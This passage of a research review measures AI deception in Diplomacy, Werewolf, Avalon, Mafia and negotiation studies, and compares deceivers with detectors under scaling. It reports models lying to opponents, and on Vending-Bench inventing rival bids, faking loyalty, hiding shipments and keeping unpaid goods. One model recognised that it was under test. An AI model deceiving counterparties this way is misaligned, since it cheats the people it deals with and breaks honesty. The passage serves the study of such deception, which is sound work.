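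*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people, though mostly on style. It classifies messages from human games by eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used more of any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres, and eventual winners used them more than losers throughout the game. The tactics may not have caused the wins, since a player in a strong position may have more to negotiate about. When language models wrote messages for the same positions, they used a different mix of tactics from people. Further training on human messages brought them closer, but a message can resemble a person's without being as persuasive.

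In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) report that a language model with extra training outperformed Cicero using only 1.5% as much data. Their method is for choosing orders for many units at once, so the result is further evidence of tactical skill but not evidence about lying. None of these 2025 results measures how well a general model deceives experienced human players.

### Separate times for tactics and lies

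For tactics, the crossing time is 34 years, counting from Diplomat in 1988 to Diplodocus and Cicero in 2022, or 20 years, counting from 2002, when hobbyists and researchers got a common framework for their programs. Both starting dates are rough, as they were for Stratego. The end date could also be 2020, when SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of players on the website where it played.

The last stretch, up to expert play, was much shorter. Moore and Fried easily exploited DipNet, from 2019, but could not exploit SearchBot, from 2020. Even if expert play began only with Diplodocus, this stretch lasted about three years. As in poker and Stratego, progress was fast once researchers had a suitable method, which here combined data from human games with planning.

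How long AI systems take to go from novice to expert at deceiving people in words is not yet known. Cicero is a reasonable starting point because in 2022 it could tell lies in ordinary English that people sometimes believed, but it was less persuasive than the people it played. Neither its results nor the 2025 tests of language models show when a system reached expert level. Wins alone could not show this either, since Cicero won most of its games against people while persuading them only half as often as they persuaded each other. A better test would hide which players were programs and count how often the programs' lies led experienced people to change their orders.

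## Avalon, Werewolf and Mafia

Cicero could win at Diplomacy by choosing good moves and telling few lies. That is harder in hidden-role games, where a secret minority has to fool everyone else to win. In 2023 or 2024, programs matched ordinary players at Werewolf played through conversation. None of the studies below tested a program against proven experts.

### Why each side needs its own score

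Werewolf and Mafia are versions of the same game. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with seven players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, and everyone else knows only their own role. Each night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer checks whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor picks someone to protect. Each day the survivors learn who died, talk, and vote one player out. The villagers' side wins by removing both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the players left.

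The rules heavily favour the Werewolves. Suppose nobody used a special power and everyone voted at random. Six players would survive the first night, two of them Werewolves, so the first vote would remove a Werewolf one time in three. After another night, the second vote would have to find the last Werewolf among four players. The villagers would lose if either vote failed, so they would win only 1/3 × 1/4, or one game in twelve. A Werewolf who wins two-thirds of the time may still be a poor liar, so win rates can be compared fairly only between players in the same role.

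A player can also be good at one role and bad at the other. For *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran a tournament in which ten language models played 22 games against each other, and rated each side of the hidden-role games separately. In The Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the majority side, 1,296, but a middling 1,076 as a spy. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B was about as good a spy, at 1,050, but had the lowest majority rating, 603.

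### Avalon without talking

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an AI system that plays five-player Avalon. Two players are spies, and each knows who the other is. The other three belong to the Resistance, and one of them, Merlin, knows who the spies are. Players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. The members of an approved team then secretly choose whether the mission succeeds, and one spy is enough to make it fail. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, a spy called the Assassin tries to name Merlin, and the Resistance wins only if the guess is wrong, so Merlin has to help the Resistance without revealing their role.

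DeepRole did not send or read messages, so as a spy it could deceive only through its votes, its proposals and its choices on missions. The most obvious trick is to let a mission succeed.

Suppose a Resistance player knows nothing about the other four, A, B, C and D. Two of them are spies, which allows six possible pairs, so each has a 50% chance of being one. A and B go on a mission, and everyone knows that a spy sabotages a mission 70% of the time. If the mission fails with a single vote for failure, C and D cannot be the pair. The four pairs with one spy on the mission would each produce that result 70% of the time, and the pair A and B would produce it 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The chance that A is a spy is therefore

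(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.42) / (4 × 0.7 + 0.42) = 57%.

If the mission succeeds instead, the same calculation gives 30%. A spy who doesn't sabotage gives up one mission but looks far more trustworthy. As in poker, the bluff works best when opponents don't expect it. If spies nearly always sabotaged their missions, a success would almost clear A and B.

DeepRole tracked these probabilities over all 60 possible assignments of roles and chose its actions using counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the poker programs. Avalon has at least 10<sup>56</sup> decision points, so DeepRole looked only part of the way ahead and used neural networks to estimate the rest, as DeepStack had done. Training took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics chip, or roughly 23,000 core-hours, about twice what Pluribus needed for its precomputed strategy.

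DeepRole then played on the website ProAvalon, where people knew which players were programs. The table compares its win rate in the fifth seat with a human's in the same seat.

| Fifth player | Other four players | Wins as a spy | Wins for the Resistance | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | Humans | 67% | 51% | 60% |
| Human | Humans | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 66% | 34% | 47% |
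| Human | DeepRole | 58% | 26% | 39% |

DeepRole's lead of 12 percentage points among humans comes from only 80 games, and is partly due to how often it was a spy. Spies win more often, and DeepRole was a spy in 54% of those games, compared with an average of 40% when two of the five players are spies. With the usual mix of roles, it would have won about 58% of its games, a lead of 10 points with a standard error of about 6, which luck could explain. The evidence for its skill at deception alone is weaker, since it led human spies by 8 points with a standard error of 7.

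Far more of the games had four copies of DeepRole and one human, and in those the program's advantage over the human is too large to be luck. But a person playing with four silent programs had nobody to persuade and was the only outsider among players with identical habits. The second problem also affected the tests of SearchBot in Diplomacy.

Serrino and colleagues describe the people on the site as avid players but had no measure of their skill. DeepRole was probably at least as good as a typical regular, which is impressive for a program that ignored the conversation, but it had not shown that it could beat the best regulars.

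### Werewolf in ordinary language

Early Werewolf programs exchanged messages in fixed codes. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) describes Deep Wolf, a program that played with four people at a time. It was clearly a novice as the Werewolf, winning 29% of its games, while people in that role won 52%. As the Seer, who has to decide when to reveal a discovery, it won 25%, while people won 60%. It did about as well as people in the other two roles, winning 56% as an ordinary Villager (people won 55%) and 44% as the Betrayer, a villager who secretly sides with the Werewolf (people won 45%). These figures are rough, because each person seems to have played only a few games in each role.

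Xu and colleagues did much better by combining a large language model with a separately trained program that made the decisions. They had noticed that language models are bad at acting unpredictably. When they asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors 100 times, it correctly explained every time that it should choose at random, but it chose rock too often. The language model showed a similar bias in Werewolf. On the first night, when Werewolves know nothing about the others and should pick a victim at random, it tended to kill the first player on the list, so a Doctor who noticed could protect that player.

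The agent's language model first sorts what it has heard into facts, probable truths and probable lies, guesses each player's role, and rates each player's reliability from 1 to 10. It then proposes several different things to say or do. Finally, a small neural network picks one of them at random, with probabilities it learned by playing many games against earlier versions of itself and against language models with fixed styles of play.

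The last step improved the agent's play. Against copies of the full agent, a version without the neural network won 61% of its games as a Werewolf, compared with 70% for the full agent. In that version the language model chose among its own proposals, which worked no better than asking it for a single action.

The researchers recruited 160 people to play ten games each. The table shows how often each kind of player won when the other six were human.

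| Seventh player | Wins as a Werewolf | Wins on the villagers' side |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the trained network | 54% | 29% |
| Full agent | 67% | 36% |
| Human | 66% | 38% |

The full agent did about as well as a person in both roles. Each win rate has an uncertainty of 5 to 8 percentage points, so the agent could have been ten points better or worse than people without the difference showing in the results. Xu and colleagues describe their recruits as average humans, and the players knew who was a program.

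The format may also have helped the agent. Players spoke one at a time in a fixed order, and Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) point out in *Hidden in Plain Text* that this restricts the free back-and-forth people normally rely on. In a live argument, a program would also have to decide when to speak, and silence at the wrong moment can look suspicious.

*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) also tests both sides, comparing a newer agent with four others, including the one from Xu and colleagues, in 100 games for each pairing and role. All the opponents were programs, so the results give little evidence of how far play has moved beyond the human level of 2023.

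### A program that only catches liars

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, built an Avalon player called GRAIL that always plays for the honest side. They began with a puzzle in which two of five players are evil. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does a mission with Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one evil player, so Eve, who went on neither mission, must be innocent. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters got this wrong, though larger models could solve it.

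GRAIL uses a probability model for such reasoning, trained on the moves from more than 100,000 online games. The language model is used only to classify, from the chat, whether each player seems more suspicious, less suspicious or the same. The program converts that answer into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, where β is small early in the game and grows later.

For example, suppose that missions and votes make a player twice as likely to be evil as good, a probability of 67%. If the chat makes the player seem more suspicious and β is 0.1, the starting odds become 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Multiplying 2 by 1.5 gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

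In a study with 44 people, three copies of GRAIL and one human played on the honest side against two human novices. The participants did not know that any of the players were programs. The honest side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 when OpenAI's o4-mini replaced it. The difference just misses significance at the 95% level (p = 0.054).

Fifteen games are also too few to show that GRAIL's side would beat novices more than half the time. The voting records provide better evidence. GRAIL was significantly better than the human players at approving teams of honest players and rejecting teams that included an evil player. That suggests it had passed novices at detecting evil players, at least in a version of Avalon without Merlin.

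GRAIL was less certain who was evil when it played against people than against language models, and Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better at deception. The win rates fit that conclusion less well. Four copies of GRAIL won 90% of their games against o4-mini and 70% against DeepSeek-R1, but only 45% against ReCon, an agent that used GPT-4.1 and considered how its moves would look to others. GRAIL won less often against ReCon than against the human novices, although with 15 and 20 games the difference could be luck.

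### General models as liars

Researchers also began testing general language models on hidden-role games without any special training. *Hoodwinked* (2023) describes a text game in which a killer tries to avoid being voted out. Language models playing the killer often lied and blamed others, which measurably changed the votes. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a review of such tests, reports that stronger models did better as killers mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion, while their other actions changed little.

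Several later studies used Among Us, a video game in which most players complete tasks around a map while a few Impostors try to kill them unnoticed. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the game alternates between private action and meetings where players discuss their suspicions and vote. What an Impostor says in a meeting therefore has to fit what other players saw it do.

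*Lies We Can See* mentions two findings from such games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2025 that deception can be detected from a model's internal activity, which human players cannot inspect in an opponent. Milkowski and Weninger found in 2026 that the models mostly equivocated and told few outright lies. Vague answers are harder to disprove, so they may be a sensible strategy, and a model that tells few lies is not necessarily a poor deceiver.

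The tournament by He and colleagues shows in more detail how models fail. In Undercover, each player receives a secret word and describes it without knowing who has the same one. A minority of players hold a slightly different word and must first work out that they are in the minority. GPT-5-mini was the only model that then switched to describing the majority's word.

In one game the majority had the word "telescope" and two copies of GPT-5-mini had "microscope". After someone mentioned an observatory, one copy talked about studying distant objects in the sky, and the pair won. Players who blended in like this went out in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word. Even so, no model was strong in the minority role.

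Models also gave away secrets. In Chameleon, everyone but one player knows a secret word, and the others must show that they know it without revealing it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word itself as a clue. But when discussing who seemed suspicious, they explained how the clues fitted the word, and GPT-5-mini named it in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. An experienced human would be unlikely to make that mistake so often.

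### Game skill and general ability

If deception in games improves along with general ability, a developer could partly predict it from ordinary tests. He and colleagues rated their ten models on the ten games that involve deception, and the order agreed with the overall ranking for 43 of the 45 pairs of models. Some agreement is expected, because those ten games make up more than half of the 18 that determine the overall ranking. The deception rating also combines both sides of each game, so a model can raise its rating by catching liars as well as by deceiving.

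Tests from outside the tournament avoid the first problem. Ratings in the hidden-role games had a rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 0.90 with ToMBench, which asks what characters in stories know and believe. However, ten models are a small sample, and the ratings still combine skill at lying with skill at detecting lies.

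In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play Mafia with one mafia member and five villagers, and gave each model separate Elo ratings as a deceiver and as a detector. They compared these with a rough measure of general ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers.

They expected a curve with three parts. A model below some level of general ability, g<sub>1</sub>, cannot really play the game, so small improvements make no difference. Between g<sub>1</sub> and a higher level g<sub>2</sub>, skill at the game rises in a straight line:

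game rating = starting rating + α × (general rating − g<sub>1</sub>).

The slope α is how many points of game rating a model gains for each point of general rating. Above g<sub>2</sub> the curve is flat again, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

All three parts appeared when the models wrote programs to play a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent can only raise the total to between 17 and 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning totals. Once a model had found this rule, greater ability could not improve its play.

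In Mafia, both deceiving and detecting deception improved roughly linearly with general ability, with no sign of levelling off. The results therefore don't show where a ceiling might be, or how abruptly models went from being unable to play to playing badly. They also include no human players, so they don't show what level of general ability a model would need to match an ordinary person.

### Whether deceiving or detecting improves faster

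The slope α was steeper for detectors than for deceivers, so lying would become harder as all models improved together. Suppose, using invented slopes, that α were 0.5 for deceivers and 0.8 for detectors, and that every player in an evenly matched game gained 200 points of general ability. The deceiver would gain 100 Elo points at Mafia and the detectors 160. That 60-point lead would raise the villagers' chance of winning from 50% to about 59%.

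In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) propose that deception improves faster than detection. They point to earlier tests in which GPT-4 lied convincingly but was easy to fool. In their 100 games of Werewolf between language models, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner.

That result is weaker evidence of the Werewolves' skill than it seems. With two Werewolves among eight players, the Werewolves would have won about 77% of games if everyone had voted at random and nobody had used special powers. The villagers' votes were evidently little better than guesses. By the end of a game, ordinary Villagers were on average less suspicious of the Werewolves than of the Seer and the Doctor, who were on the Villagers' side but often held back information.

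The experiment shows that detection was poor, but not which skill was improving faster. Measuring that would require comparing weaker and stronger models, as Engels and colleagues did. Agarwal and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many statements they analysed and how many were deceptive, so the lying rates they report are hard to use.

The tournament by He and colleagues mostly supports the view that detection gains more. As a villager in Werewolf, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its votes against a Werewolf, compared with 16% for the weakest model and 39% expected from random voting. Discussion accounted for a large part of GPT-5-mini's advantage, since its villagers won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without. Across all models, removing discussion raised the Werewolves' win rate from 56% to 73%, so discussion helped the villagers more than the Werewolves.

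However, practice may help deceivers more than villagers. He et al. had GPT-5-mini play ten games of Werewolf against itself, read the full records and write advice for its next games. With this advice, its Werewolves won 67% of games against an opponent without it, up from 37%. Its villagers improved only from 63% to 72%. The advice included inventing a consistent character before lying and reusing the same explanation everywhere.

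The model needed no retraining for this, which suggests that a general model can sometimes improve at lying very quickly. But the gain did not carry over to two other games, and it shrank when the model revised its advice after further practice. When GPT-5-mini wrote advice from the rules alone, its Werewolves did worse than before, winning only 18% of games. They had learned to propose trial votes on the first day, and the villagers usually voted against whoever proposed one.

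On balance, the evidence suggests that detection improves faster than deception as models become generally more capable. But this evidence comes from language models catching other language models, and may not apply to people trying to catch them. One exception comes from tests by Rahimirad and colleagues, in which honest players using the largest version of Llama 3.1 won less often than those using a smaller one, because they tended to agree when evil players asked to join a mission.

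### GPT-4o and human liars compared

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people at Mafia. They ran 35 games in which GPT-4o played all ten parts, two of them mafia, and compared them with 28 human games from an existing collection. A second model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each transcript without being told the roles and named two suspects. The researchers treated a wrong guess as a sign of good deception.

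In a ten-player game with two mafia members, two random guesses find at least one of them 38% of the time, because the chance that both miss is 8/10 × 7/9, or 62%. The figure is 40% for the human games, which had slightly fewer players on average. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo found at least one mafia member after reading up to a given day, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
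|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) |
| All | 52% (111) | 59% (87) |

The overall gap is about six percentage points, but it falls to four after subtracting the success rate of random guesses. Kao and colleagues report no test of significance. If all 198 transcripts were independent, a gap of six points or more would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same game counts again for each day it lasts. The reversal on day four is no more reliable, since it is based on 17 transcripts.

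The texts also differed greatly in length. GPT-4o wrote about 110 words per message, while people wrote about 6. GPT-4o also sent nearly four times as many messages, so a typical GPT-4o game ran to about 30,000 words and a human game to about 430. The detector might have missed clues in so much text, or the human liars might have been easier to detect because they wrote so little.

Kao and colleagues reply that length cannot have overwhelmed the detector, because it did better as transcripts grew longer. But later days also add votes and deaths, which are useful clues, so the detector could improve from day to day and still do worse on GPT-4o's games than it would have on shorter versions of them.

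A more basic problem is that every player in the GPT-4o games was GPT-4o. A liar that writes exactly like the honest players is hard to identify, whether or not it lies well. The same model might have stood out at once among people who write six words at a time. The human players also set a low standard for deception. They were crowd workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the researchers had to discard 16 of the original 44 games because people did not vote or had technical problems.

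Based on this experiment, GPT-4o could be somewhat better than these crowd workers at hiding, about equal, or somewhat worse. A much better test would have GPT-4o and people take turns as the mafia in the same human group, the design Xu and colleagues used for Werewolf.

### Time to ordinary human level

In conversational Werewolf, AI systems went from novice to ordinary human level in between eight months and about a year and a half. Deep Wolf, which won far less often than people when playing the Werewolf, dates from February 2023. Xu and colleagues first released their work in October 2023 and published the version with the results above in 2024. The two programs played different versions of the game with different people, so the interval is approximate.

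The eight-month interval would be five or six years if it started with the programs that used fixed codes, since Xu and colleagues cite one from 2018. Those programs could not talk to ordinary players, so they hardly count as novices at the same game. But eight months understates the work involved, because the later agent got its language and much of its reasoning from a general model that others had spent years developing.

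DeepRole was already about as good as regular players at silent Avalon in 2019, and nobody seems to have measured an earlier program against people. There is therefore no separate figure for how long AI took to go from novice to expert play in this version of the game.

The time AI systems need to reach expert level is unknown for all of these games. The most experienced opponents in any of the human tests were regulars on ProAvalon, but their skill was not measured. The other opponents were recruits, novices or crowd workers. The tests also used language models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may play considerably better than those tested.

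## Negotiation

Negotiators can gain by lying, as Werewolves and poker players can, but they also need the other side to agree. By early 2026, a general language model could do about as well as trained business students when negotiating against them. None of the studies below tested a program against proven professionals, and it is hard to define an expert negotiator.

### What a lie can earn

Suppose Ann and Bob have to divide a hat, a book and a ball, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each knows only how much they themselves value each item.

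| | Hat | Book | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Ann | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Worth to Bob | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If Ann admits that the ball is worthless to her, Bob can count on getting it and hold out for the book as well. Ann then gets 6 points and Bob gets 7. But if she pretends to want the ball, she can offer to give it up in return for the book. She then gets 10 points and Bob gets 4.

The usual score is a player's share of the surplus, where the surplus is what both sides together gain from a deal compared with walking away. If a deal is worth u to a player and walking away is worth b, that player's share is

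(u − b) / (sum of u − b for both players).

Ann's lie raises her share from 6/13 (46%) to 10/14 (71%). But Bob might refuse, and then both get nothing. If Ann would have scored 6 points for certain by being honest, lying raises her expected score only if the talks fail less than 40% of the time.

Negotiation differs from two-player poker, where one side's loss is always the other's gain. The risk of failing to reach a deal also can't be eliminated in general. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites a 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite that when a buyer and a seller both have private limits, no rules can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade while leaving both free to refuse and giving neither a reason to lie.

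### Feigned interest in 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a program at Facebook to negotiate in English over how to divide books, hats and balls. They first collected 5,808 negotiations between crowd workers, who earned 15 cents for each one and a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The whole set of items was worth 10 points to each worker.

A neural network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers improved it in two ways. First, they had it practice against a fixed copy of the imitation network, with points as the reward. They kept the copy fixed because the messages drifted away from human language when both sides learned. Second, they had the program plan ahead. Before each turn, it generated 10 possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the one with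 the best average result.

They then tested each version with crowd workers and told the workers that their partners were human. The scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Version | Program's score | Human's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| With practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

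Only the version with both improvements outscored its human partners, but it scored lower than the version with planning alone because people so often walked away. Pairs of people in the original data averaged 6.0 points each, apparently also counting failed negotiations as zero. The version with both improvements had practised against the imitation network, which was much easier to pressure into concessions than a person. Against that network, it reached a deal 94% of the time and won by 8.3 points to 4.2.

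Planning also made deception possible. People in the data were generally honest, so a program that only imitated them would seldom produce a deceptive message. A program that planned could choose such a message if the conversations it simulated ended well.

In one example, the program valued two hats at 5 points each, and four books and a ball at nothing. It began by offering the ball in return for everything else. The human refused, saying the ball was worth nothing to them, although it was worth 2 points. The program then asked for just the hats and gave up the books, as if that were a concession. It got 10 points and the human got 6. If the human had known that the books and ball were worth nothing to the program, they could have held out for one of the hats and won 8 to 5.

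The tactic was crude because the program simply asked for too much and then backed down. It often just rephrased the same demand every turn, and it annoyed people by opening messages with "Deal" and then making a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of feigned interest but did not measure whether it raised the program's score.

### Ruthless agents and walkouts

Language models walked away from tough negotiators that were also language models, as people had from Lewis's toughest program. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations over prices, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness).

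Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals. When they reached a deal, they earned less than cold agents, while dominant agents took more. In a hypothetical case, an agent that reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations and takes 45% of the surplus averages about 41% per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 70% and takes 55% averages about 39%.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics, and it drove away so many partners that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal, and it did well.

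The competition measured warmth of tone, not honesty, so it doesn't show whether lying helped. Its results are also correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. However, two successful agents gained from controlling information. The one that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations prepared a detailed strategy and hid its reasoning, and its opponents still rated it highly. The other used a technical trick, which would not work on people, to get opposing models to reveal their limits. It claimed a lot of value but ranked near the bottom for opponents' satisfaction.

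### Whether lying paid

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested lying more directly. They had copies of the same model bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller both sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some games, the researchers told one side both price limits and told the other only its own limit and a range for its opponent's.

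In all five models, the informed side captured only 28% to 42% of the surplus, although in theory it should capture most of it. It tended to make concessions towards the other side's ambitious offers.

The models on the informed side gained little even though they were willing to mislead, which is roughly what one would expect of a novice. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on average, on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information. In one case, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95, about 51% more, and called it a fair price.

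Agents trained with a reward for profit got better deals and became less honest. Training the buyer and seller together favoured the seller and reduced the total gain, which in this game means that more negotiations failed.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *PieArena* that lying was associated with a small advantage when different models negotiated with each other. Always lying, against a side that never lied, was associated with getting about 3 percentage points more of the surplus. The lying may not have caused this, since models that lie more may also bargain better in other ways. Grok 4 got competitive results with a lie rate of about 11%, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

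Models often lied more when only the price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price-only negotiations leave more room to bluff because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives an example of a false cost claim from a negotiation in which a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller knew very little about each other. Models with less to hide can be tough in other ways, such as by making final offers. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents did so in 17 of 30 negotiations with full information, but in 5 of 30 with coarse information.

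### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues also ran the most demanding test against people, in which GPT-5 bargained against students who were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

However, the students always played the sellers. If the exercise favoured buyers, part of GPT-5's lead came from its role, and there were no comparable games between students to rule this out.

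The second exercise, a negotiation over several terms of a job offer, avoided this problem because the students played both roles. They had also had a lesson on such negotiations just beforehand. Over 40 sessions, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The reported p-value of 0.27 implies a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points, so GPT-5 could have been slightly better than the students or clearly worse.

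GPT-5 did well at finding deals that suit both sides. In another job negotiation, two copies of it achieved 96% of the maximum joint gain, while 23 pairs of students averaged 87%. But two copies of a model may interpret each other's messages more easily than two people do.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) also reports that 216 people and several leading language models earned comparable surpluses in games with several players, though each group traded among its own kind. Bayesian programs, which update their estimates of other players' values, earned the most. They made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected.

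In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, buying and selling their belongings. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in markets where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

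The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as those with the stronger agent did. Anthropic did not measure lying, but the result shows that people can lose a negotiation without realising it, unlike in poker, where players can see their losses in their chips.

### Lies in simulated shops

The most elaborate lies come from Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers and haggling with them by email. The website Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier it was a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", and the price fell by 40%. The model had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

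That lie worked in the simulation, but it might have failed with a real supplier, which could have checked its own records to see how much the customer had ordered.

Later models deceived in other ways. The table combines the results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with TechRepublic's account of Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

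| Model | What it did to suppliers | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented rival bids | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Hid duplicate shipments | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms | $9,235 |

All four models deceived their suppliers, so comparing them reveals little about how much deception earned. Claude Opus 4.8, which did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, might offer a better clue. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no sign of the deception that Andon Labs had found in other recent Claude models. Honesty may have cost Opus 4.8 some money, since Opus 4.7 had talked suppliers down to about half the price. But Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that had nothing to do with refusing to lie. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus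 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty.

An honest model has also won. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics to beat Opus 4.7 in Arena, the version of Vending-Bench where models compete, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was promoting OpenAI's own model, though the underlying results came from Andon Labs.

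General ability does not guarantee good bargaining. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model of late 2026, came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. It recognised the test and suspected that the people it dealt with were fake. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its rank may understate how well it would bargain if it believed the business was real.

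### Why there is no crossing time

Negotiators have no common scale of skill like the rankings of chess and Diplomacy players or the recorded winnings of poker professionals. A buyer may get an excellent price because the seller was desperate, and outsiders rarely learn either side's limits.

It is also unclear what an expert negotiator should maximise. Vaccaro and colleagues scored their agents on the value they claimed, the value they created with their partners, their partners' satisfaction and the speed of the talks. An agent that ranked among the best on one measure could rank among the worst on another. Each negotiation was also a one-off, so an agent could lie without having to face the same partner again. In a long business relationship, the partner might discover the lie and demand better terms or leave.

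The best available starting point is June 2017, when Lewis's imitation network lost to crowd workers. Earlier programs, such as Diplomat in 1988, mostly negotiated by exchanging fixed types of moves. In February 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 was roughly level with trained students. Programs therefore went from novice level to that of trained students in less than nine years. It may have taken much less time, because nobody had given earlier models the same exercises.

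Whether that counts as expert level depends on how good the students were. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz, which found that trained students perform comparably to professional negotiators. But matching an average professional is a lower standard than Libratus met in poker, where it beat top specialists. If an expert should clearly outperform trained students at deals with several issues, GPT-5 had probably not reached that level, and the crossing time is more than eight years. GPT-5 may already have reached expert level in bargaining over price alone. The newer models that Andon Labs tested could be better at both, but they haggled with simulated suppliers rather than people.

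A proper test would pit a model against professionals with long records of success, such as union negotiators or corporate buyers, and pay them according to their results. Researchers would run each exercise twice with the roles reversed, as in duplicate poker, and would not tell the professionals which opponents were programs. Some pairs would meet repeatedly, so that a lie could damage later deals. To find out what deception contributes, the researchers would also need a version of the model that bargains just as hard but may not make false statements.

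Judging by the spread of results in the job-offer exercise, such a test would need only about 70 negotiations to distinguish an average share of 55% from an even split at the 95% confidence level. Detecting a typical winning margin in poker takes tens of thousands of hands.

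## General language models at the poker table, 2023 to 2026

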